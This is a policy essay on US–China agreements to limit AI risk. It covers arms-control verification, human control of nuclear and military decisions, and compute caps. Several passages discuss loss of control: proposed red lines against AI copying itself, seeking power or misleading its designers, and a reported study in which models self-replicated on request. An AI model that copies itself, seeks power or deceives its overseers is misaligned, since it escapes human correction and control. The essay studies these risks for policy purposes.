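Governments seldom give each other's inspectors unrestricted access, even though it would make cheating easy to detect. According to *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019), this is because an inspector who can check whether a military base holds banned missiles can also learn how to attack the base.

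Monitoring has to show enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the other side would rather exploit what it learns than keep the agreement. It could exploit the information by attacking, for instance, or by building weapons suited to the weaknesses it has found. If satellites and spies can't detect cheating well enough on their own, the two sides can make a deal only when

least transparency that deters cheating ≤ most transparency that security allows.

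Suppose China promises not to train models above a certain size, and the United States wants to check a Chinese data centre. In this example, with invented numbers, China would gain 3 from an undetected training run and lose 2 if the Americans caught it. If d is the chance of detection, China expects no gain from cheating when 2d ≥ 3(1 − d), so d must be at least 60%. Suppose also that the agreement is worth 5 to the United States. China can then safely allow monitoring as long as the Americans could gain no more than 5 by exploiting what they saw.

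| Type of monitoring | Chance of detecting a secret run | What the US could gain by exploiting the information |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites and public data on electricity use | 40% | 0 |
| Sealed meters that report total computing use | 70% | 1 |
| Inspectors who count chips on site | 85% | 4 |
| Inspectors who read training code and logs | 98% | 9 |

Either meters or chip counts would work, whereas satellites alone detect too little and reading the code reveals too much. If a secret run became worth 18 to China instead of 3, deterrence would need a 90% chance of detection. Only inspectors who read the code could detect runs that reliably, and China could not safely admit them, so the deal would fail even if both sides sincerely wanted it. A meter with a 92% chance of detection would make the deal possible again if it revealed no more than the current one.

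Coe and Vaynman's own model also includes the cost of arming in secret and the chance that the effort succeeds before anyone notices, so a state that can arm quickly needs closer monitoring. They find that the main results still hold when both sides can arm and both accept monitoring.

One surprising result is that a deal would be possible, however tempting cheating was, if monitoring revealed nothing except cheating. A state that broke the agreement would gain no head start, because its rival would know immediately and could respond as fast as it would have without a deal. This partly answers the worry that a few months of secret AI development could produce a lasting lead, since the development would no longer be secret. But the result depends on near-perfect monitoring, which nobody has shown to be possible for AI.

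### Evidence from arms control

Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but failed to limit armies or air forces. Shipyards built battleships in the open over several years, so spies and newspapers could tell whether a country was cheating. Aircraft factories could switch quickly from civilian planes to bombers, so limits on bombers would have required inspections. Britain refused inspections because its Admiralty feared they would reveal how far its stocks of war material had fallen, and ministers worried that France would then stop believing in Britain's promise to defend it against Germany.

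Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but went on obstructing inspectors. The office that hid the weapons programmes also handled Saddam Hussein's personal security. The United States was helping Iraqis who wanted to overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Inspectors who searched Saddam's palaces thoroughly enough to rule out weapons would also have learned how he protected himself. Senior American officials took his resistance as evidence that he had weapons to hide.

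Coe and Vaynman believe that without this problem Iraq would have accepted full inspections and the 2003 war would not have happened. That is hard to establish, because if Washington wanted to remove Saddam regardless of what weapons he had, inspections could not have satisfied it.

Cold War talks on freezing nuclear forces failed in 1964, but a later round produced an agreement once satellites could monitor missiles in fixed silos. Intermediate-range missiles were harder to monitor because they travelled on mobile launchers, so the United States proposed inspections at any place and time. American officials then realised that they could not accept Soviet inspectors in their most sensitive factories.

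The final treaty on these missiles relied on narrower inspections, and two changes helped make it possible. American negotiators devised a sensor that could tell whether a missile leaving a factory was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted missiles made at the same site. Soviet leaders also became less worried about inspections after concluding that their military was mainly hiding waste and incompetence.

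The arms races in these three periods account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. The failures were costly, but this figure doesn't measure how much of the spending was due to fear of inspection. Coe and Vaynman chose their cases for variety, so their cases show that the problem arises in very different settings, but not how often it decides the outcome.

Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* points out that verification matters only after both sides are seriously open to a deal. Vaynman's later work also gives domestic politics a larger role. Her 2026 book, summarised in New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*, argues that uncertainty after a change of leader or a period of unrest can enable arms control. Better monitoring can save an agreement that both sides want, but it is unlikely to persuade a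 state that doesn't want one.

Limits on AI would probably be a hard case. Coe and Vaynman expect the most trouble where a military capability resembles civilian activity, where a state can produce it quickly at many sites, and where monitoring would expose other secrets. The same chips can train a model or serve ordinary customers, and inspecting a data centre could expose a company's research methods and its clients' information. However, the largest data centres are at least as hard to hide as a battleship.

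Governments also want to keep the civilian benefits of AI. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes this as a general dilemma, since almost all technology has both military and civilian uses. Coe and Vaynman give an extreme example from the 1930s. The great powers could have banned all motor vehicles, which would have made limits on mechanised armies much easier to check, but at a huge cost to their economies. A ban on all large data centres would similarly make limits on AI easier to check but do great economic harm.

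A neutral monitor could help by looking at everything and reporting only whether each side had complied. Both governments would have to trust it to report cheating and to keep out the other side's spies, and the CIA's infiltration of weapons inspection teams in Iraq gives them reason to doubt that. Monitoring from a distance is easier in open societies, where journalists and companies publish a great deal, so the United States pressed the more secretive Soviet Union for inspections during the Cold War. For the same reason, Washington could well want more access to Chinese sites than Beijing wants to American ones.

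### How the Open Skies Treaty limited what aircraft could see

Rivals can also agree in advance on how much an inspector's equipment will show. The best-known example is the *Treaty On Open Skies* (Government of Canada, 2002), which allowed members to carry only four kinds of sensor on their observation flights and limited the ground resolution of each. Ground resolution is the smallest distance between two objects at which a sensor still shows them as separate, so a smaller number means a sharper picture.

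| Sensor | Sharpest resolution permitted |
|---|---|
| Optical cameras | 30 centimetres |
| Video cameras | 30 centimetres |
| Infrared scanners | 50 centimetres |
| Sideways-looking radar | 3 metres |

The sensors had to be commercially available to every member, so no country could gain an advantage by flying secret equipment. On the way to and from the observation flight, crews had to cover or disable the sensors with devices that could be removed or operated only from outside the aircraft. The treaty also banned equipment for collecting electronic signals, so a photography flight could not double as an eavesdropping mission.

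Within these limits, members had very wide access. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a country had to give at least 72 hours' notice and finish its flight within 96 hours of arriving. The host could propose changes to the route for safety reasons but could not put any territory off limits for other reasons, including secrecy.

The members also checked each other's equipment, and their engineers could agree on what a camera was able to see even when their countries were hostile. In June 2014, a few months after Russia annexed Crimea, TASS's *US certifies Russia's new surveillance equipment for Open Skies flights* reported that the United States had approved a new Russian digital sensor. By then, all 34 participating countries had certified it.

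However, strict limits also reduce what states can learn. The Open Skies treaty's 30-centimetre pictures are less detailed than the 25-centimetre satellite images that companies sell, so the flights may have offered some members little they could not buy. Good sensor rules also could not protect the treaty from worsening relations. *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*, from the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, lists Open Skies and the treaty on intermediate-range missiles among those that states have abandoned.

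An AI agreement could apply the same principle with a meter that reported only total computing use. Engineers from both countries would first have to certify that the meter could neither underreport computing use nor send out anything else. That may be harder to establish for a device that runs software than for a camera with a known lens.

### Sharing locks for nuclear weapons

Sometimes a government wants its rival to have a safety technology. The United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, the locks against unauthorised nuclear detonation. The early locks were simple enough to explain safely. Bucknall and colleagues draw this example from Jeffrey Ding's *Keep your enemies safer* (2024), a study of such transfers.

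Simplicity matters because advice is easiest to share when it can be given without revealing the secret it protects. A specialist can describe a lock on a door without describing what is in the room. A lock that worked only as part of the warhead's electronics would have been much harder to explain safely.

The United States did not manage to do the same with China or Pakistan. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) attributes this partly to a lack of earlier contact between experts, even though circumstances otherwise tended to favour cooperation. American and Soviet experts had earlier contact to build on. American officials also feared that the locks, by improving control over launches, would encourage Pakistan's government to keep nuclear weapons at a higher state of readiness, which might have raised the overall risk.

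Washington therefore shared the technology with its most powerful enemy but not with two countries that threatened it less, which suggests that the degree of hostility was not decisive. Three cases are too few to say whether simple designs or personal contacts mattered more. If contacts matter, the recent history of US–China nuclear security work is discouraging. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI, 2026) reports that strategic competition has derailed official engagement, although experts from both countries met unofficially near Beijing in July 2026.

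Bucknall and colleagues suggest that states could share a technique that reliably made AI systems less likely to copy or improve themselves without human approval. As with the nuclear locks, states would have to describe the technique without revealing anything sensitive, and nobody knows whether they could. If it depended on the details of how a developer trains its models, explaining it would reveal those details.

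### Can safety research be kept apart from capability research?

RAND doubts that a government can share AI safety technology without also helping its rival build better AI. Some techniques serve both purposes directly. Developers can use RLHF to train a model towards freedom and equality, or towards Chinese Communist Party ideology. A rival can repurpose others, for example by using a test of hacking ability to train a model to hack.

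Safety research may also produce unexpected insights. Interpretability researchers study how a model works internally, mainly to judge whether it is safe. RAND says their discoveries have inspired more efficient model designs in a few cases. Such designs are especially valuable to developers with fewer chips, including Chinese companies under US export controls.

A broader version of the American worry about Pakistan applies to AI. Armies are more likely to use AI systems that are more reliable, and RAND warns that China might put slightly safer but still unreliable systems into military roles where a failure could start a crisis. The danger would then grow even though the safety technique worked as intended.

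Skeptics of this caution reply that China's skilled researchers will discover most of the same techniques anyway. RAND accepts that this is partly true but argues that even a few months' lead could matter, particularly if AI progress speeds up. The skeptics' argument also weakens the case for sharing, because if Chinese researchers would find a safety technique in six months without help, sharing it brings the safety benefit forward by only six months.

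What a state gains or loses by being cautious depends on the technique. RLHF is a poor candidate for secrecy because researchers have already published it. Bucknall and colleagues cite a paper by a Peking University team when they describe its effect on both safety and capability. An unpublished way of getting dangerous knowledge out of a model is a much better candidate for secrecy.

RAND suggests concentrating on less technical subjects, such as how companies manage risk, which capabilities should trigger alarm, and how to run a government safety institute. Americans might also learn from China. When RAND wrote in January 2025, all three of China's existing AI regulations required some form of incident reporting, while US policymakers were still discussing the idea.

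This avoids giving away most technical secrets, but RAND admits that some of these exchanges could make a rival more willing to use AI. Any safety measure that works may have that effect, however carefully the two sides choose their topics. A government has to judge whether the added safety outweighs the added use. American officials reached opposite conclusions about sharing the same kind of nuclear weapon lock with the Soviet Union and with Pakistan.

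## Agreements on nuclear weapons, misuse and loss of control

The nuclear locks that the United States shared with the Soviet Union guarded against one narrow danger, an unauthorised detonation. Extreme risks from AI are more varied. Preventing an army from letting software make decisions that kill huge numbers of people calls for restraint by a rival's armed forces. Preventing a terrorist from using a model to help make a weapon calls for controls on who can access the models of the rival's companies. Preventing an AI system from escaping its developers' control calls for rules about what those companies build. Two governments could therefore make progress on one of these risks and none on the others.

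### Human control over nuclear weapons

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Dawn reported that an official Chinese summary made the same point. Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, told reporters in the White House's *On the record press gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024) that the two countries had never made such a statement before.

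The pledge required little of either country. Neither had to retire a weapon, cancel a programme or admit an inspector, and Sullivan said he saw no imminent risk that anyone would hand control of nuclear weapons to AI. The United States had already gone further on its own in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, promising to keep a human "in the loop" for "all actions critical to informing and executing decisions by the President" on nuclear use.

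The word "informing" matters because a leader makes a nuclear decision after sensors pick up a possible launch, software or an analyst judges whether it is an attack, and staff prepare options. The Lima statement covers only the leader's choice. A president could keep that choice and still depend on AI for every earlier step, with a few minutes to decide and no independent way to check the warning. The Los Angeles Times later described the accord as keeping AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons, which would be a much broader commitment than the one in the readout.

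The steps before a decision to use nuclear weapons can matter more than the decision itself. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that it was a false alarm and told his superiors so. He had no authority to launch missiles, so a rule about who decides to use nuclear weapons would not have stopped the Soviet Union from automating his job.

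Neither government can check whether the other is keeping the pledge. How each country divides work between people and software depends on procedures inside its most secret networks, which satellites can't observe. An inspector who could examine those networks would also learn how to disrupt them. Coe and Vaynman describe this problem in arms control generally. Even a thorough inspection could be out of date after the next software update.

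The pledge is believable mainly because few leaders want to give away the power to start a nuclear war. That could change if one side feared that a first strike would kill its leaders before they could respond, since an automatic system would then seem like a way to ensure retaliation.

### The Shenzhen understanding on military decisions

The agreement Trump and Xi are said to have reached in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 is broader and much less clear. The main account comes from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who described it on CNBC the next day. As The Straits Times reported, he gave more than one version during the interview, and they don't mean the same thing. The official Chinese account, in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), differs from Bessent's versions.

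| Wording | Who used it | What it would cover |
|---|---|---|
| Humans "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes | Bessent | Every military decision, down to one drone's choice of target |
| AI not "autonomous for major military actions" | Bessent, in the same sentence | Large actions only, with "major" undefined |
| No "major military operation" launched without a human involved | Bessent, later in the interview | Only the start of a large operation |
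| AI "always remains under human control" | Xi, as reported by Xinhua | All AI, with no mention of armed forces |

If an admiral orders an attack on an enemy fleet and a swarm of drones then picks its own targets, the operation passes Bessent's last test, because a human launched it, but fails his first. Even the first test is less strict than it sounds, because an officer who approves hundreds of machine recommendations an hour is "involved" in each of them.

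Xinhua also reported Xi as saying that the two countries should work towards human control. It reported an agreement to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole, but none on human control. Bessent may well have described the conversation accurately, but VOA didn't find the understanding in any written statement, whereas both governments put the nuclear pledge in writing in 2024.

Trump has added few details. He announced "joint guardrails" at a press conference on 20 November but did not say what they would contain or when officials would negotiate them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). He also told NBC that he and Xi thought some minimal guardrails would be a good thing. Asked what "minimal" meant, he said they had not gone into definitions, HuffPost's Greek edition reported.

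A promise about ordinary military decisions is harder to keep than one about nuclear weapons because autonomy is useful in battle. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that China's army wants AI to speed up its decisions so it can act before its opponents. The United States has similar ambitions. On 30 September, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the military's use of AI and drones (Frudd 2026, *Bessent*, The Epoch Times). Both efforts are compatible with Bessent's narrowest wording but would be hard to reconcile with his widest.

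Domestic law could make up for some of this vagueness. Frudd notes that Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills in June to preserve human accountability and judgement as the American military adopts AI. Congress has not passed them. If it did, American commanders would have to follow them regardless of what the presidents said in Shenzhen, and the Chinese government could read what the laws require.

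Liao thinks the two sides first need to work out which decisions must stay with people. Without clear limits, he argues, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on whatever an AI system recommends. He also sees a lack of concrete scenarios for how an AI error could start or prolong a war. Officials could write such scenarios together, such as one in which a system mistakes a fishing fleet for an invasion. They could use invented forces and equipment so that neither side would have to describe a real weapon.

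### Keeping dangerous help from terrorists and criminals

The second problem is misuse by people who work for neither government. *'Always under human control'* (Stan, 2026) reports that after the Washington summit in September 2026, the Chinese government said the two countries could jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI. Both have an interest in doing so, since an engineered disease would soon spread to both countries.

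Criminal software also spreads easily across borders. In May 2017, the WannaCry attack locked computers around the world and demanded payment to unlock them. It disrupted British hospitals and electronic payments at Chinese petrol stations. The United States blamed North Korea, an ally of China.

But the two governments don't always see misuse as a shared problem. Bessent told CNBC that AI-based attacks come from foreign models, which he called "predominantly Chinese", and that the best defence was for American companies to stay ahead. If the US government blames misuse on Chinese models, Chinese officials may take any proposal for joint safeguards as a demand to hold back their own industry. Sullivan told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials naturally suspect a trap in any American proposal to limit a capability.

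The most promising measure, screening orders for synthetic DNA, has little to do with AI models themselves. Companies make DNA to order from sequences that customers send them. Someone who wants to build a virus from scratch needs that physical DNA, however good a chatbot's advice is. Canadian scientists showed in 2018 that mail-order fragments were enough to rebuild horsepox, a relative of smallpox. Companies can screen orders by comparing each one with a database of dangerous organisms and checking who the customer is. Many large suppliers already do so voluntarily.

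If companies with 95% of the market screen their DNA orders, a determined terrorist will go to the other 5%, so screening would stop far fewer than 95% of such buyers. A careful buyer can also split an order among several companies so that none of them sees anything suspicious. The United States and China both have large DNA synthesis industries, so matching legal requirements in the two countries would close many of these gaps. The rules would reveal little, since the most dangerous pathogens are already well known.

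Some of the work would be more sensitive. Bruce Wittmann and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2025 that AI protein-design tools could rewrite toxins so that screening software missed many of them. Software makers then issued patches, which caught most but not all of the redesigned toxins. American and Chinese experts would need to keep exchanging such fixes without sharing a list of the sequences that still get through.

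Safeguards on AI models are harder to agree on. A company can train its model to refuse dangerous requests and run a second program that blocks harmful answers. This works while customers use the model on the company's own servers, but anyone can retrain an open-weight model to stop refusing. A serious agreement might therefore require companies to keep some models closed, or to leave dangerous material out of the training data. Keeping models closed would be a bigger concession for China, given Xi's support for open-weight models.

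Copying a model can also remove its safeguards. In April 2026, the Los Angeles Times reported, Trump's science and technology office alleged in a memo that Chinese groups were running "industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models. Distilling a model means training a new one on its answers, which reproduces much of its ability at a fraction of the cost. The office said the copiers deliberately strip out the safeguards, but it did not accuse the Chinese government of endorsing the campaigns. If the accusation is right, better safeguards on American models would do less good than they appear to, and the United States would benefit greatly from Chinese enforcement against the copiers.

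Both governments also have reason to protect model weights, the files of trained parameters, from theft. A gang that stole them could run the model without a company monitoring its use. But each government most fears theft by the other's intelligence service, so American security officials are very unlikely to tell Beijing how they protect the files. Each side could still promise to make its own companies meet a basic level of security against criminals, without exchanging details.

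A promise not to steal from each other would be more ambitious, and the precedent is poor. In 2015, President Barack Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would conduct or knowingly support online theft of trade secrets for commercial gain. The Los Angeles Times reports that the US government now believes its Obama-era cybersecurity agreements with China disadvantaged American companies.

Both states want to hack as well as stop hackers, which limits what they can agree on about cyberattacks. At the Lima meeting that produced the nuclear statement, Biden also raised deep concerns about Chinese cyberattacks on civilian infrastructure. WannaCry relied on a Windows flaw that the US National Security Agency had found and kept for its own use until someone leaked its tool for exploiting the flaw. Had the agency told Microsoft earlier, users everywhere would have been safer, but American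 spies would have lost a way into other people's computers. An AI model that finds such flaws quickly makes that choice harder, because a government could either report or exploit each flaw the model finds.

The United States and China have both renounced biological weapons under a 1972 convention, so neither can openly claim a military use of biology that it needs to protect. This is a good reason to expect an agreement on DNA orders before one on hacking tools.

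### The nuclear non-proliferation precedent

Rival states have cooperated before to stop the spread of a weapon that they kept themselves. In 1967, during the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to accept inspections of their nuclear material. In return, they got access to civilian nuclear technology, and the nuclear powers promised to negotiate in good faith on disarmament.

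The two superpowers sometimes acted together on this shared interest. In August 1977, Soviet officials warned Washington that South Africa seemed to be preparing a nuclear test in the Kalahari Desert. American images supported the warning, several governments put pressure on South Africa, and it did not carry out the test.

United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, is a closer precedent for an agreement on AI misuse. It requires every state to have laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and other non-state groups. The United States and China both voted for it.

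Non-proliferation has had serious failures. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. China denounced the treaty for years as a way for the superpowers to protect their monopoly, and joined only in 1992. Governments without frontier models might make the same objection to an agreement between the United States and China on who may have dangerous AI.

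The physical differences are at least as important. A bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which inspectors can weigh and which usually takes a large plant to produce. A trained model is a file that a thief can copy without removing the original. AI models, unlike bombs, also have millions of paying customers who use them for ordinary work. The nuclear precedent is good evidence that bitter rivals can want to keep a dangerous technology from the same people, but much weaker evidence that they could do so with software.

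### Red lines against loss of control

With loss of control, the danger comes from the developers themselves, including the companies that each government most wants to succeed. The most specific proposals have come from scientists. The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together researchers from China, North America and Europe. In March 2024, participants in Beijing, who included the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, called for five red lines that no AI system should cross:

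- copying or improving itself without explicit human approval and help
- acting to increase its own power and influence unduly
- substantially helping anyone design weapons of mass destruction
- carrying out cyberattacks by itself that cause serious financial loss or equivalent harm
- consistently misleading its designers or regulators about whether it could cross the other lines.

The third red line covers misuse and overlaps with the measures against terrorists. The others are harder to apply than they look. In December 2024, Xudong Pan and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai claimed in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* that two openly available models could already copy themselves. They gave each model tools for operating a computer and told it to make a working copy of itself. One model succeeded in 50% of trials and the other in 90%.

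Whether this crossed the line depends on how one interprets the line. The researchers asked for the copy, so a human had arguably approved it, and the model's files were easy to access on the machine. But the Beijing participants wanted no system even to be *able* to copy itself without approval, and a model that can do it on request probably could. A regulator would need to decide which interpretation applies and choose a test before a company could know what it was forbidden to build.

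Later dialogues began to address those details. In Venice in September 2024, participants asked governments to prepare jointly for AI emergencies and to make developers show that their systems do not cross the red lines. In Shanghai in July 2025, they called for red lines that outsiders can verify.

In September 2025, the Nobel Peace Prize winner Maria Ressa announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the United Nations General Assembly. Its signatories, more than 200 prominent people, urged governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026. They suggested examples but left governments to choose the lines.

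Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, responded within days, telling the Security Council that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI". But the same week, Trump told the General Assembly that his government would lead an effort to enforce the ban on biological weapons with an AI verification system. The United States was more open to a narrow ban on weapons it had already given up than to general limits on AI. In August, the General Assembly had voted to create a scientific panel and a regular dialogue on AI, but gave neither the power to prohibit anything.

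Governments had come closer to a usable red line at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024. Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and the Chinese developer now called Z.ai, promised to define the point at which a model's risks would become intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below that point. But each company sets its own threshold, so a company that wants to go ahead with a model can raise it.

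Chinese scientists took loss of control seriously before Chinese diplomats did. Four people who attended the Geneva talks in May 2024, two months after the Beijing statement, told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to export controls. By November 2026, Xi was saying that AI must always remain under human control. This is a real change in what Chinese officials say, but it doesn't show that China would stop anyone from building a promising model.

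### How Mythos changed the American position

The Trump administration came to these talks late. Sullivan says he urged its incoming officials to continue the dialogue Biden had begun, but that they took a far more laissez-faire view and seemed uninterested. Then, in spring 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and withheld it from general release. The Los Angeles Times reported that people across the industry and government saw it as an unprecedented cyberweapon, able to break into government databases, banks and hospitals.

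Officials told the newspaper that alarm over Mythos in both capitals had led to quiet discussions about an emergency channel. Before Trump's visit to Beijing in May, a senior official said the White House wanted to use the meeting to open a conversation on AI, although its form was undecided. The two presidents agreed at the meeting to launch a dialogue between their governments, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*

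Mythos made Washington more willing to talk, but did much less to build support for limits on AI. Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, said at the time that there was "almost no support" among American policymakers for formal talks on AI governance, because they saw a winner-take-all race. Four months later, on the eve of the Washington summit, Trump said he expected no guardrails and wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" (Political Wire, *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026).

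By November Trump was announcing guardrails with Xi. Mythos alone can't explain that second change. KJZZ points to growing technology outages in the United States, which had led Trump to replace the White House cyber director.

Beijing's alarm may also have come partly from a fear of falling behind. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department under Biden, says many Chinese technologists were impressed by Mythos "to the point of despair", and that some think they may never catch up with their American competitors. A government with that fear has a reason to talk about limits, since they would slow the leader most, but also to spend more on its own models. American officials who suspect that China wants limits in order to slow the United States will be wary of whatever it proposes. China can argue that the duty to stop falls on American companies, because they are the ones racing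 towards systems that might escape control.

### Do declarations change anything?

Sceptics can point to what happened after Lima. Sullivan admitted at the time that he had no assurance Trump would implement the nuclear statement. By his account, the new administration let the dialogue drop, and only the arrival of a frightening new model revived it. Sceptics can also cite the scientists' red line on self-copying. Pan and colleagues announced that two models had crossed it, but no government treated this as a violation because none had adopted the rule.

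Promises that nobody can check may do harm. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 ban on biological weapons, which had no inspections, and then ran a vast secret programme to make them while other countries gave up theirs.

Sullivan replies that "you need to start somewhere, basic principles, and build from there". He later called the Lima statement a "breaking of the seal" that showed the two governments could agree on something about AI. The history of weapons in space supports him. In 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union said they did not intend to put nuclear weapons in orbit, and the UN General Assembly welcomed this in a resolution. The promise was easy to make because neither had firm plans to do so. Four years later, they made it binding in the Outer Space Treaty.

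The space promise concerned one definite act, so the treaty's negotiators knew what they were prohibiting. The Lima statement is nearly as specific. Officials could extend it by listing the steps before a nuclear decision that a person must also carry out, such as confirming a warning of attack. It would be harder to extend what the presidents said in Shenzhen, because officials would first have to agree on what it meant. Red lines against loss of control would be the hardest to develop, because the next document would have to specify which models American and Chinese companies may not build.

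## Limits on AI development and how compliance could be checked

A ban on dangerous models would require recognising them before a company builds them, and nobody can do that reliably. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) therefore proposes checking instead that nobody uses AI chips for very large training runs. Training a model takes an enormous number of arithmetic operations, and models trained with more of them have generally been more capable. A cap on the number of operations would be easy to write into a treaty, but checking it would take a large and intrusive inspection system.

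### Who has proposed slowing down

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The letter states that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress", according to Fortune (2026), and asks the US government to support an international effort to develop them. It doesn't call for a stop or a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains that the signatories appealed to the US government because many people in the industry think a slowdown may soon be necessary, but no company can risk slowing down alone.

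In an essay on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to improve their models more slowly. He proposed independent safety evaluators inside the companies, coordination among developers and more international cooperation, according to NDTV Profit's *China Differs On Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call*. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk backed him. But Amodei also wants the United States to keep its lead and tighten its export controls, so to Beijing his plan looks like a request that China slow down while it is behind.

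*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would cap the size of training runs and prohibit research leading towards superintelligence, while leaving today's beneficial AI applications in use. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, four of which set a cap. Scher and colleagues set the limit at 10²⁴ operations per training run, another proposal sets it at 10²⁵, and two set it at 10²⁷. Outside researchers estimate that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, released in 2023. The strictest cap would therefore prohibit another training run of that size, while the loosest would allow runs about 50 times larger.

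### Why both governments refuse

Trump rejected a slowdown on 26 September, just after Xi's visit to Washington. *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026) quotes him as saying, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," and reports that he compared warnings about AI to other fears he considers hoaxes. House Speaker Mike Johnson said a moratorium would make the country lose its competitive edge over China, according to *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026).

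It is less clear how much Trump ruled out in his speech in Shenzhen on 19 November. Hürriyet Daily News' *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'* (2026) reports that he opposed any form of "globalist" regulation, but Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* gives the word as "robust". Opposing only "globalist" regulation leaves room for a deal with China alone, while opposing "robust" regulation would rule out any serious cap.

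China's foreign ministry replied to Amodei that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). State media were harsher. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reported that China Daily called the American executives' appeal a "coordinated play" to preserve US dominance and said a global safety framework without China "is not quite global".

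In a fuller answer the next day, ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said governments should promptly strengthen safeguards to keep AI from getting out of control, with the United Nations as the main channel, according to Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026). He also said no single country or company could find the solution alone. Some of China's objection is therefore about who sets the terms.

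Better terms might not be enough. *China is scared of AI* (Chan, 2026) argues that Chinese companies and policymakers see no crisis that would justify slowing down, because they think rapidly self-improving AI is still a long way off. The companies are trying to catch up. In a sign of change, the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned in November that an "intelligence explosion" could threaten human survival. But the *Qiushi* article didn't call for slower development, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026).

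Lee (2026) notes in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* that neither government agreed to slow AI development at the September summit. A cap on development is not feasible while that remains their position. If a serious accident changed their minds, they would still need a way to check each other's compliance, which could take years to develop.

### What inspectors would have to do

Each country would first declare its large data centres, and the other could check the declaration against building permits, company documents and satellite images. Epoch AI, a research group, has already catalogued data centres from public sources, and Koopmanschap and Barten report that its catalogue covers sites holding 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Governments could find more, because Epoch looked only for large, visible sites. They could start checking with today's methods, but a cheating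 country could omit a site from its declaration or spread its chips among buildings too small to declare.

Inspectors would then count the chips. The leading method for new chips is to track each one from the factory to the data centre where it will run. This looks practical because few companies are involved. TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and only ASML of the Netherlands makes the most advanced lithography machines. Governments could halt production as a last resort.

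Chips that companies have already sold are harder to count. Epoch could trace 15.7 million of the 20.2 million to the company that owns them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the rest, which would leave perhaps a million unaccounted for. Smugglers could also divert new chips in transit, and tracking would fail if a country had a factory that inspectors could not enter.

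The next task is to verify what the counted chips are doing. Scher and Thiergart would first exclude computers that cannot support a large training run, such as an individual's PC, and then check the rest. Proposed tools include cameras, resident inspectors, mechanisms built into the chips, and sensors that measure a cluster's power use and network traffic from outside. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker and colleagues, 2025) covers several of these.

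Inspectors could also rerun part of a declared training run. The developer would save copies of the partly trained model during training, and inspectors would repeat randomly chosen stretches to see whether they get the same result. If 5% of the stretches were falsely reported, 60 random checks would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one. This would expose a false account of a declared run, but not a run that the developer left out of its records.

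Koopmanschap and Barten consider these methods sufficient for known sites, because inspectors who were still unsure could have the power cut off. Shutting down a data centre is crude but already possible. The methods that would let legitimate work continue are unfinished, and a cheat could try to disguise training as ordinary customer use or rely on older chips without built-in security. Koopmanschap and Barten work for the Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns on existential risks, and they assess only technical feasibility. Coe and Vaynman's condition implies that a government might refuse these inspections on security grounds even if they worked perfectly.

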